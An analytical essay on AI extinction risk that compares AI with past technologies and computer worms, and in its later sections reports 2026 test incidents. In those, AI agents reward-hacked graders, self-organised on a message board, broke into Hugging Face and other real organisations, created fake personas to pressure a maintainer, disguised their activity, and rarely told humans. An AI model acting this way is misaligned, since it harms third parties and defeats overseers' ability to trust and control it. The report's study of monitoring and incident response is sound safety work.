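A system has a goal, as the term is used here, if it selects actions because they lead towards some outcome. It doesn't have to be conscious or want anything. A thermostat barely qualifies, because all it can do is switch the heating on and off to reach a temperature. Goals add risk mainly by making unlikely combinations of events more likely. Freitas-Groff observes that killing every human by accident is difficult, and that goal-seeking makes human extinction more likely. Suppose that five independent safeguards stand between a technology and human extinction, and that each has a 10% chance of failing by accident. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If a system searches for a way past each safeguard and succeeds half the time, the chance is 1 in 32.

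In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, describes a study that supports the first half of Freitas-Groff's claim. He and two colleagues asked whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try. They judged that exploding all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough to eventually revive the species. Extinction looked possible through a combination of engineered diseases, if something also reached the communities that had isolated themselves, or through the secret production of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer concludes that none of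 these scenarios could happen by accident. The team examined only three known threats, so there could be an accidental route they did not consider.

Independence, the second property, means acting without an operator. A lorry needs a driver, so the number of drivers limits the harm that lorries can do, and any driver can refuse or stop. A land mine needs no operator once soldiers have buried it, and mines go on killing people for decades after a war ends. Independence also removes the chance for a person to reconsider, as Petrov did when he doubted the missile warning of 1983.

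The third property, adaptation, means that a system changes course when people try to stop it. A system with both goals and adaptation is goal-directed. Lead and CFCs could not adapt. Because lead could not adapt, children's blood lead fell once governments removed it from petrol.

Most safeguards rely on technology having no goals of its own. The AI Futures Project points out that ordinary cybersecurity works because of three simplifying assumptions. Defenders can be sure that some programs, such as their own spam filter, are not plotting against them. Their attackers spend less than a government would, and no hacker can overturn the legal system that protects the victims. A very capable AI system with hostile goals would break all three assumptions. The project accepts that ordinary safeguards might work indefinitely if AI never became very intelligent and never pursued goals.

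A technology can have one or two of these properties without being very dangerous. A land mine is independent but has no goals and cannot adapt. The chess program AlphaZero selects moves to win and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, but it can only move pieces on a board.

### Catastrophes without goals

A catastrophe does not require a cause that has goals. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt sorts the causes of mass death and extinction into regional or global natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. He reasons that a cause of global harm must either start at a global scale or have some way to reach it, such as replication or coordination.

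Only the coordinated groups have goals in the ordinary sense. The 1918 influenza virus had none, yet it spread without an operator, and viruses adapt to people's defences through mutation and natural selection. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives a more destructive example from the Late Devonian period, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated about three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

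A system with all three properties still needs enough ability to be a danger to a whole species. Chimpanzees have goals, need no operator and change their behaviour when something obstructs them, but as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no great ape except humans has caused extinctions. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. He spreads that figure over all eight great ape species to get an average of about 6%, and over some 450 primate species to get about 0.1%. He also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of the mice was never in their hands.

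Goals matter most at the end of a catastrophe, when few victims are left. Steinhardt explains that predators rarely finish off their prey, because they starve once the prey becomes scarce. Human hunters were an exception because they could live on other food while a species dwindled, had tools and worked in groups. Around 34% of mammals went extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% at the normal rate, although climate change contributed too. The losses were smallest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences.

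Mammoth hunters wanted meat, and presumably none intended to exterminate mammoths. Pursuing a goal can therefore be fatal to others even if the pursuer isn't hostile to them, provided the pursuer doesn't depend on them.

Steinhardt thinks AI has some features of both organisms and organised groups. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, and people could train it to coordinate in much larger groups than the 150 or so that humans evolved to live in. Using his judgement rather than his data, he estimates that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance he gets from history alone of an event killing a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. He counts the harmlessness of earlier technologies as a reason for a lower estimate, but gives it limited weight because almost none of them could replicate, adapt and coordinate.

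### Other explanations for the safe record

Having no goals is only one possible reason why past technologies caused no existential catastrophe. The table compares it with five others, using three of the worst harms that technologies contributed to.

| Explanation | Leaded petrol | Ozone depletion | First World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | Lead could not evade a ban, but its makers delayed one | CFCs could not evade the treaty | Railways had no goals, but the governments that used them did |
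| Slow spread | People had decades to act and mostly did not | Nobody looked for the harm for about 40 years | Rival states used the time to build more railways |
| Local, visible failures | Workers' deaths were visible, but low-level poisoning was not | The harm was global and invisible | The harm was visible but covered much of Europe |
| Need for human workers | Ending production soon ended most exposure | Chlorine stayed in the air after production fell | Mutinies weakened armies |
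| Limited destructive power | Lead harmed almost everyone but killed a small share | The limit was far off if production had kept growing | Most shells killed only people near the front |
| Luck | Little sign of it | Industry used chlorine instead of bromine | Little sign of it |

Slow spread explains the least, because extra time helps only if people are looking for the harm and can agree to act. The explanation that failures stay local and visible fits exploding boilers and crashing trains, but not these three cases, where the harm was continental or global. Something else must have kept it from becoming existential.

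Dependence on human workers better explains why past technologies were safe, especially in war. In 1917 soldiers in nearly half of France's divisions refused to attack, and the Russian army collapsed. In November 1918 a mutiny by sailors at Kiel set off the revolution that brought down the Kaiser. The war could continue only while millions of people cooperated, and a weapon that needed no soldiers would have removed this limit.

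The best single explanation for the safe record of past technologies is their limited destructive power. No likely amount of leaded petrol could have killed everyone, and neither could any army of 1914. Their lack of goals therefore looks less important, since even a steam engine that pursued goals could have done little harm. This explanation weakened when nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, and since then the safe record has depended more on deterrence, careful officers and perhaps luck.

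These explanations overlap. Machines needed workers partly because they had no goals, so a critic can fairly count some of the success of the "workers" explanation in favour of the objection. Even so, one can explain the record without mentioning goals, and it is quite possible that past technologies would have been just as safe if they had had goals.

### Why the record cannot settle the question

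We can't tell from the history of technology whether past technologies were safe because they had no goals. To find out, we would need to compare technologies with and without goals, as a researcher studying whether exercise prevents heart disease compares people who exercise with people who don't. Past technologies can be compared by how fast they spread, how visibly they failed and how destructive they were. But none of the 24 technologies on Lipsey's list had goals, beyond devices such as thermostats that aim at a single fixed target. Their record is therefore consistent both with the theory that goals make no difference and with the theory that goals are usually fatal.

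This difficulty makes the record of past technologies weaker evidence of safety, but it is not itself evidence of danger. The claim that goals would make AI far more dangerous needs a separate argument.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects more broadly to using "technology" as a reference class. She calls this a bucket error, meaning that it groups different things together because they share a name. Ploughs, hair clips and computer viruses are all technologies, but nobody could work out from that how much harm each can do. She thinks "weapon" or "alien mind" might describe AI just as accurately, and either would lead to a different forecast.

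The class of general-purpose technologies is narrower than the one she attacks, but her criticism still partly applies, because economists chose its members for their breadth, not their hazards. A defender can reply that narrowing the class leaves fewer cases. A class restricted to inventions that pursue goals and match human abilities would have no past members, so a forecaster would have nothing to count.

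Some threats outside technology do have goals, and Freitas-Groff's reference classes allow a rough comparison. Across his measures, an average of 6.7% of species die out within a comparable fifty years of a much more capable species emerging. That is more than a thousand times his 0.005% average for known extinction threats such as asteroids and bioterrorism. He thinks the lower figure is probably too low a benchmark for AI because AI could pursue goals.

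The gap cannot measure the effect of goals, though. The species that died out were mostly animals with small ranges and slow breeding, while humans live almost everywhere and can plan. The known threats also include bioterrorism, which is carried out by people with goals. The comparison suggests only that more capable newcomers have historically been a greater risk to less capable species than asteroids have.

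### Discounting the record

A forecaster who thinks the record is partly relevant can count each past technology as a fraction of a case. If she gives each one a weight of w, n technologies count as w × n cases, and the Jeffreys formula becomes 0.5/(wn + 1). Statisticians use the same method, called a power prior, to borrow data from an older medical trial that only partly resembles a new one. She would set w to 1 if she saw AI as one more general-purpose technology, and to 0 if she wanted to ignore the record.

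The table applies this to the 24 technologies. The fourth column uses the lighter of the two 1% priors from the earlier calculation, the one with the weight of a single case. The last column applies the same weights to the 95% upper bound.

| Weight (w) | Cases that count | Estimate starting from 50% | Estimate starting from 1% | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2% | 0.04% | 11.7% |
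| 0.5 | 12 | 3.8% | 0.08% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 15% | 0.3% | 71% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% | 100% |

The 50% in the bottom row is the Jeffreys prior's starting figure. It would be the same for any new technology, so it is not a finding about AI. As the weight on the evidence falls, the estimate returns to the prior. In the fourth column, it rises back to the forecaster's initial 1% for the same reason.

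Both columns rise by a factor of 25 from the top row to the bottom. With priors as weak as these two, 24 clean cases can therefore reduce the starting estimate by at most a factor of 25. People whose estimates of AI risk differ by more than that must disagree about something besides how much weight to give the record.

Being unsure whether the record applies at all weakens the reassuring argument much more than counting every case at half weight does, because any serious chance that the record is irrelevant keeps a large part of the prior in the estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI is just like the earlier technologies and a 50% chance that it has nothing in common with them. Starting from the Jeffreys prior, her estimate is the average of 2% (if the record applies) and 50% (if it doesn't), which is 26%, compared with 3.8% at half weight. Starting from 1%, her estimate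 is 0.5%, compared with 0.08% at half weight.

More examples of safe technologies would not help determine whether AI belongs with the 24, because those technologies would have been equally likely to turn out safe either way. The probability that AI belongs with them has to be based on knowledge about AI, and nobody has measured that probability.

### The argument that AI has no drives

Some prominent sceptics think the objection fails because AI will have no dangerous goals unless somebody builds them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, but the goals must come from somewhere else, so a machine could be highly intelligent without wanting anything. The computer scientist Yann LeCun adds that people's urge to dominate comes from their evolution as social primates, which AI has not gone through. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023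 that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes and rejects a version of this argument. According to the argument, nobody worries that a robot vacuum cleaner or a model aeroplane will turn murderous, because such an impulse would have nowhere to come from. AI should be no different, since companies will train it to do what people ask.

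Amodei, who runs Anthropic, answers that training an AI system is more like growing something than building a machine. Engineers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line, and they cannot be sure what they have produced. The training itself could produce impulses. He suggests, as possibilities rather than predictions, that a system might imitate the many stories in which AI rebels, take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humans deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else.

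The sceptics are right that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, but the objection from goals does not depend on desires. AlphaZero had no competitive instinct and still pursued victory relentlessly, because its training rewarded winning. LeCun wants to build AI that plans its actions to meet objectives, including safety rules. He therefore expects AI to have goals and is confident that designers can choose them well.

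Critics of the sceptics often reply that nearly any goal gives a system reason to gain power. A system trying to prove a theorem or design a drug will do better with more money and computers, and it will fail if somebody switches it off. In the strong form of this argument, a system trained on many such tasks learns that power is useful and eventually takes it from people.

Amodei rejects the strong form, saying that it treats a story about incentives as a proof and wrongly assumes a system must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He thinks AI systems behave in more varied ways because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. He makes the more modest claim that a system could be intelligent, independent, persistent and hard to control all at once, and that with enough variety in how such systems behave, some may be dangerous.

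Freitas-Groff answers the strong form of the argument with evidence from animals. If almost any goal led an intelligent system to gather resources at others' expense, we should expect intelligent animals to do so too, but most have left their neighbours alone. This counts against treating the argument as a law. It is weaker evidence about systems with abilities well beyond a chimpanzee's, because humans are the only example.

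Goals need not be hostile. Freitas-Groff cites a study of birds on islands where people had introduced other animals. Each new predatory mammal species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eating mammals had no such effect. The risk depended on whether the newcomers' aims conflicted with the birds' survival. Most human requests to an AI system don't conflict with anyone's survival, and a system that sorted photographs would have little reason to harm anyone. But hunters with an ordinary aim and enough skill can destroy a species without meaning to, as happened with the mammoths.

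### Intelligence without resources

Even a hostile AI system might be unable to do much harm. Richards and his co-authors, who are AI researchers, make this case in an essay for the magazine Noema. They argue that species cause extinctions by competing for resources, by hunting, and by changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. AI does not compete with people for energy and chips because people supply them. It cannot hunt, and its effect on the climate depends on what people build.

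They also argue that a superintelligent system would try to preserve people because it would see that it needed them, much as people need plants for oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and repair crews. Robotics is advancing more slowly than software, because software can copy itself almost instantly and machines cannot. Each step towards full automation would take years and be visible, so people could stop the process. They accept that if everything were automated, a system might decide that it no longer needed people.

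Vermeer's team reached a similar list of requirements from the opposite direction, by trying to make extinction work. An AI system would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launches or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people after society collapsed

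The first is a goal, the third requires adaptation, and the fourth is the most extreme form of independence. Vermeer thinks a system would fail if it lacked any of the four, but that somebody could plausibly create one with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, argues that extinction would not require advanced weapons or much speed. Once people had permanently lost control, an AI system could take as long as it needed, and could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that looks for a single sudden disaster. But the argument assumes that people have already lost control, and the Noema essay is mainly about how hard that would be to bring about.

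The argument that AI would depend on people is stronger against extinction than against disempowerment. If AI needed people, it would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to leave them in charge. People depend on wheat and cattle, and neither has any say over its future. Dependence would protect human control only while people could still threaten to withdraw their labour, and a system that could persuade or pay enough of them might not face that threat. Richards and colleagues consider manipulation and recommend teaching people to recognise it, as companies do with fraudulent emails. This training is sensible for current frauds but a weak defence against a system better at persuasion than any person.

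### Goals supplied by people

Even if the sceptics are right that AI will never have goals of its own, people can still give it goals. Amodei imagines a country of geniuses who follow every instruction, in effect mercenaries, and asks what a terrorist or a dictator could do with them. Richards and colleagues agree that misuse of AI could kill huge numbers of people, and add that the AI would not have to be very clever. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which has no goals but fires nuclear weapons under certain conditions.

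People who wanted to cause mass death have usually lacked the ability. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about an apocalypse, and had money and trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but nobody died because they had grown a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Two years later they released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. The cult had a hostile goal, but its lack of skill limited the deaths, and AI might supply that skill.

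The record of past technologies is better evidence about misuse of AI than about loss of control, because people supplied the goals in the past cases, as they would in misuse. A forecaster could reasonably give that record a weight near 1 when estimating the danger of AI as an instrument of war, and a much lower weight for an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes. But the first estimate would not be very comforting, because general-purpose technologies have been used in war to kill people on a mass scale, and they have not caused extinction largely because their destructive power was limited.

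### Computer worms

The computer worm is the nearest precedent for a technology that acts by itself. Once released, it needs no operator, and its author may be unable to stop it, as Robert Morris found in 1988.

Slammer, a computer worm that appeared on 25 January 2003, is the clearest example of how independence adds to a technology's risk. The worm was 376 bytes long and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Each infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. The number of infections at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached about 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, at least 75,000 of them, which was too fast for people to stop it. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and flights.

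Slammer could not adapt, so it was easy to stop once people understood it. Administrators blocked the kind of traffic it used, and it had no other way to spread. WannaCry, which locked files on more than 200,000 computers in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, had a similar weakness. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed and registered the address, which halted most of the spread within hours.

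Stuxnet, which security companies discovered in 2010, came closer to having a goal. It searched for the controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, then changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It infected roughly 100,000 computers but did almost nothing to those that were not its target. Stuxnet therefore had simple versions of three of the four things on Vermeer's list: an objective, control of a physical system and a means of concealment. But its developers, who most experts believe were American and Israeli, had worked out every step in advance. It could not keep operating without people, and it could not invent a new method when engineers removed it.

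The Conficker worm adapted to countermeasures because its creators updated it. It infected millions of computers from November 2008. Every day, each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. In February 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering the addresses in advance so that the worm's creators could not use them. Within weeks the creators had released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, far more than the group was used to handling. The group blocked most of them with help from the organisations that run internet domains in over 100 countries.

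Worms are reassuring evidence about independence on its own. Dozens have spread around the world without an operator, and none has caused anything near a mass-casualty event, although their limited destructive power explains this at least as well as good defences do. They are much weaker evidence about all three properties combined, because only their authors could change tactics. Conficker's authors took weeks to respond to the defenders, who used the time to organise. A worm able to write its own next version could have responded much sooner.

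## Whether today's AI systems pursue goals and act on their own

The programmers who made computer worms wrote out in advance everything the worms would do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. The three disclosures are the best evidence so far on whether current AI has the goals, independence and ability to adapt that past technologies lacked.

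All three cases happened during tests of hacking skill. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the most the models could do. The cases therefore show what today's systems can do in unusual conditions, but are weak evidence about how everyday products behave.

### The three incidents

OpenAI's case was the largest. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan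 Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

They found that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents got into its servers and copied some private data. According to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the research team at the security company Recorded Future, Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or software. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

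After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told to attack fictional companies, and their prompts wrongly stated that they had no internet access. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. In another run, a model published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

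AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

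The rates are about 1 run in 23,500 for Anthropic and 1 in 12 for AISI, but neither measures how often AI agents misbehave. AISI's agents had open internet access, while most of Anthropic's test environments have no internet connection. The model also mattered, since 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs.

### Where the agents' goals came from

These agents clearly chose actions for the outcomes they led to, so they had goals in a minimal sense, one that a thermostat barely meets. It is harder to say whether those goals came only from the tasks people gave them or whether the agents also had goals of their own, which they would pursue whatever the task.

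The main evidence is the reasoning that the models wrote before they acted. Investigators use it to infer what an agent believed or wanted, though it may be an incomplete record of what drove the agent's behaviour.

Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. Within hours, the agents had worked out what their flags must be without using the flaw. But they believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

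| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. The main reason was understanding the scorer for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are approximate because the investigators had no time to check the model's sorting carefully. Still, nearly all of the agents apparently wanted to pass the test.

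The instructions allowed only the specified flaw, so an agent that followed them would have reported that its task was impossible. The agents instead pursued a passing score, a behavior AI researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating. If so, the immediate goal came from the task, but training had produced an unintended general tendency to seek high scores.

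Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this explanation. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that made cheating possible, then placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated outside systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says it does not believe cheating was the sole cause.

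Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own problems and worked instead for what they called the "collective". Some of them volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn about the scorer. OpenAI suspects this cooperation came from training models to work in teams.

This self-sacrifice is some evidence against the idea that any capable agent will protect its own existence. The agents gave up their runs after a little persuasion, but the evidence is not strong because many volunteers thought they had already failed or had little computing budget left. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials are evidence for a related idea, that power is useful for almost any goal. Nobody had asked for those credentials, and the agents collected them in case they helped.

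Neither finding shows a goal that would outlast the test. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing "a goal of its own" in the runs it reported. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the task it had set, and that they deceived in the process without being told to. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Companies have a reason to prefer this interpretation, but the METR and Redwood investigators, who took no payment from OpenAI, found much the same motives in the transcripts. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

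### Acting without an operator

OpenAI writes that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and the transcripts support this. Many agents ran for days and organised themselves. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the message board while that agent was active, and appointed others to recruit volunteers. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

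People still supplied everything the agents needed to run. OpenAI's staff launched them, set their tasks and gave each a limited computing budget, and an agent stopped when its budget ran out. In the previous section's terms, the agents were independent in the way a land mine is. They fell far short of Vermeer's fourth requirement for causing extinction, the ability to keep operating without people after society collapsed.

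The agents were also unreliable. They overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan before going ahead. Their worst mistake was misjudging the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier with the flags they already had, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

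The investigators also found AI unreliable in their own work. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers, to read transcripts that were too long for people to read in the time available. The model missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. The investigators judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. Current models can work for days without supervision, but people cannot yet trust the results without checking them.

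The agents' poor reliability did little to protect Hugging Face. Recorded Future notes that most of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions in the attack were parts of failed attempts. But the agents needed only a few successes, and they could keep trying with almost no consequences for themselves.

### Adapting to obstacles

Administrators could stop the Slammer worm by blocking the traffic it used, but closing a single route was less effective against OpenAI's agents. One group built a message board during training in May and June. In early July, staff who did not understand the board's importance erased it when they rebuilt a system the agents had overloaded. By 8 July, agents in a new set of tests had built another. These agents had no memory of the first board, so no single agent had evaded a countermeasure, but the same kind of model had found a similar solution to the same kind of problem.

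Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Some mistook the lockout for a fault and waited, and one told the others that its access no longer worked. But between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The clearest case of an agent responding to human opposition comes from AISI. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A worm like Conficker would have needed its creators to make such a change. AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so it may have been adapting to what it thought was a game.

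OpenAI's agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though the ones the investigators found were small tests aimed at the scorer. Only three to six agents in the whole set considered telling a person what was happening, and none did. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they could have missed skilled concealment.

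Some agents held back for ethical reasons, but this was rare. A few left the message board after seeing what the others were doing. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. But the agent that vetoed the email was still using systems it had no right to use.

The models in Anthropic's three incidents reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then decided it was not, partly because the computers' date was 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. A newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, an agent that can change its plans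 when it meets an obstacle can also abandon them, so its ability to adapt need not always harm people.

### Accident, governance failure or agency

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, interprets the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary accident of a complicated industry. It relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which followed the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that unexpected failures are inevitable in some complex, tightly connected systems, even under flawless management.

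The attack fits this account fairly well. It combined impossible tasks, a shared software system, models trained to cooperate and a published paper describing the test, none of which was dangerous alone. Perrow thought society might need to redesign or abandon technologies with this problem. The essay argues against this view on the grounds that accidents can cost less than redesign and that people learn from them. It recommends building the capacity to respond over banning types of experiment.

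The essay's own history of the Morris worm makes this less reassuring. The emergency team set up after the worm had four part-time workers at first, and an international network took until about 2005 to develop. The essay concedes that there is no time to spend another two decades building a response. It also quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, who worries more about swarms of agents that attackers will launch on purpose.

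Recorded Future blames poor governance. It argues that testers who remove a model's safeguards should strengthen everything around the model, with isolated networks, resource limits, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives good evidence for this view. It reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity in late May. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

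In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By the end of August, it had also named two alignment failures: motivated reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The third interpretation is that the incidents show independent agency. OpenAI itself calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence (2026), calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. A reader replied that a simpler explanation might be that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate and hide information. This is probably right, but it describes a goal-directed system. The agents need not have had hidden motives, but they still chose a target nobody had given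 them.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026) reports that, in the largest incident, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. This makes it implausible that the incident was a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, as some commentators suspected, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

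The three serious interpretations are compatible. Poor governance explains why nothing stopped the agents, and the accident theory explains why nobody foresaw the combination of causes. Neither explains why the agents went looking for Hugging Face. A poorly supervised steam engine can explode, but it cannot go looking for anything. On this evidence, current AI has all three properties to a limited degree, and its goals come mainly from its tasks and training.

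### How people regained control

People discovered what the agents had done in all three cases, but after very different delays. They did not stop every attack. Anthropic found its incidents in the records of earlier runs, and its research model had ended its attack on its own.

| Tester | Start | Discovery | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Message board on 8 July, main attack on 11 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | Many runs ended on 12 July for unknown reasons, Hugging Face cut off access on the 13th, and OpenAI began stopping its tests on the 19th |
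| Anthropic | April, for the earliest run | Review of old transcripts on 23–24 July | Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July |
| AISI | 25 July | Security alert on 28 July | Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert |

The attack on Hugging Face was already fading when the company shut the agents out of its systems. The eleven agents that investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them but do not know what it was, so the attack's decline is poor evidence that people were in control. Anthropic's case is worse in one respect, because neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

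AISI's response is the best evidence that people can correct current agents. Its staff ended the runs quickly once they knew what was happening, and the maintainer had already refused the malicious code. AISI adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert, and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The developers also changed how they train their models. OpenAI withdrew the main model from use, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, then resumed most of it with an automatic monitor. Before the incidents, it had undone three days of training on one model in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its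 training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults.

The companies could make these corrections because they held the models, ran the computers and could read the agents' reasoning. An outsider who launched similar agents on purpose would have no reason to stop them. Reading the reasoning also helps only while models write down what they are doing. Anthropic tries not to train on this text because doing so might teach a model to hide its real reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs.
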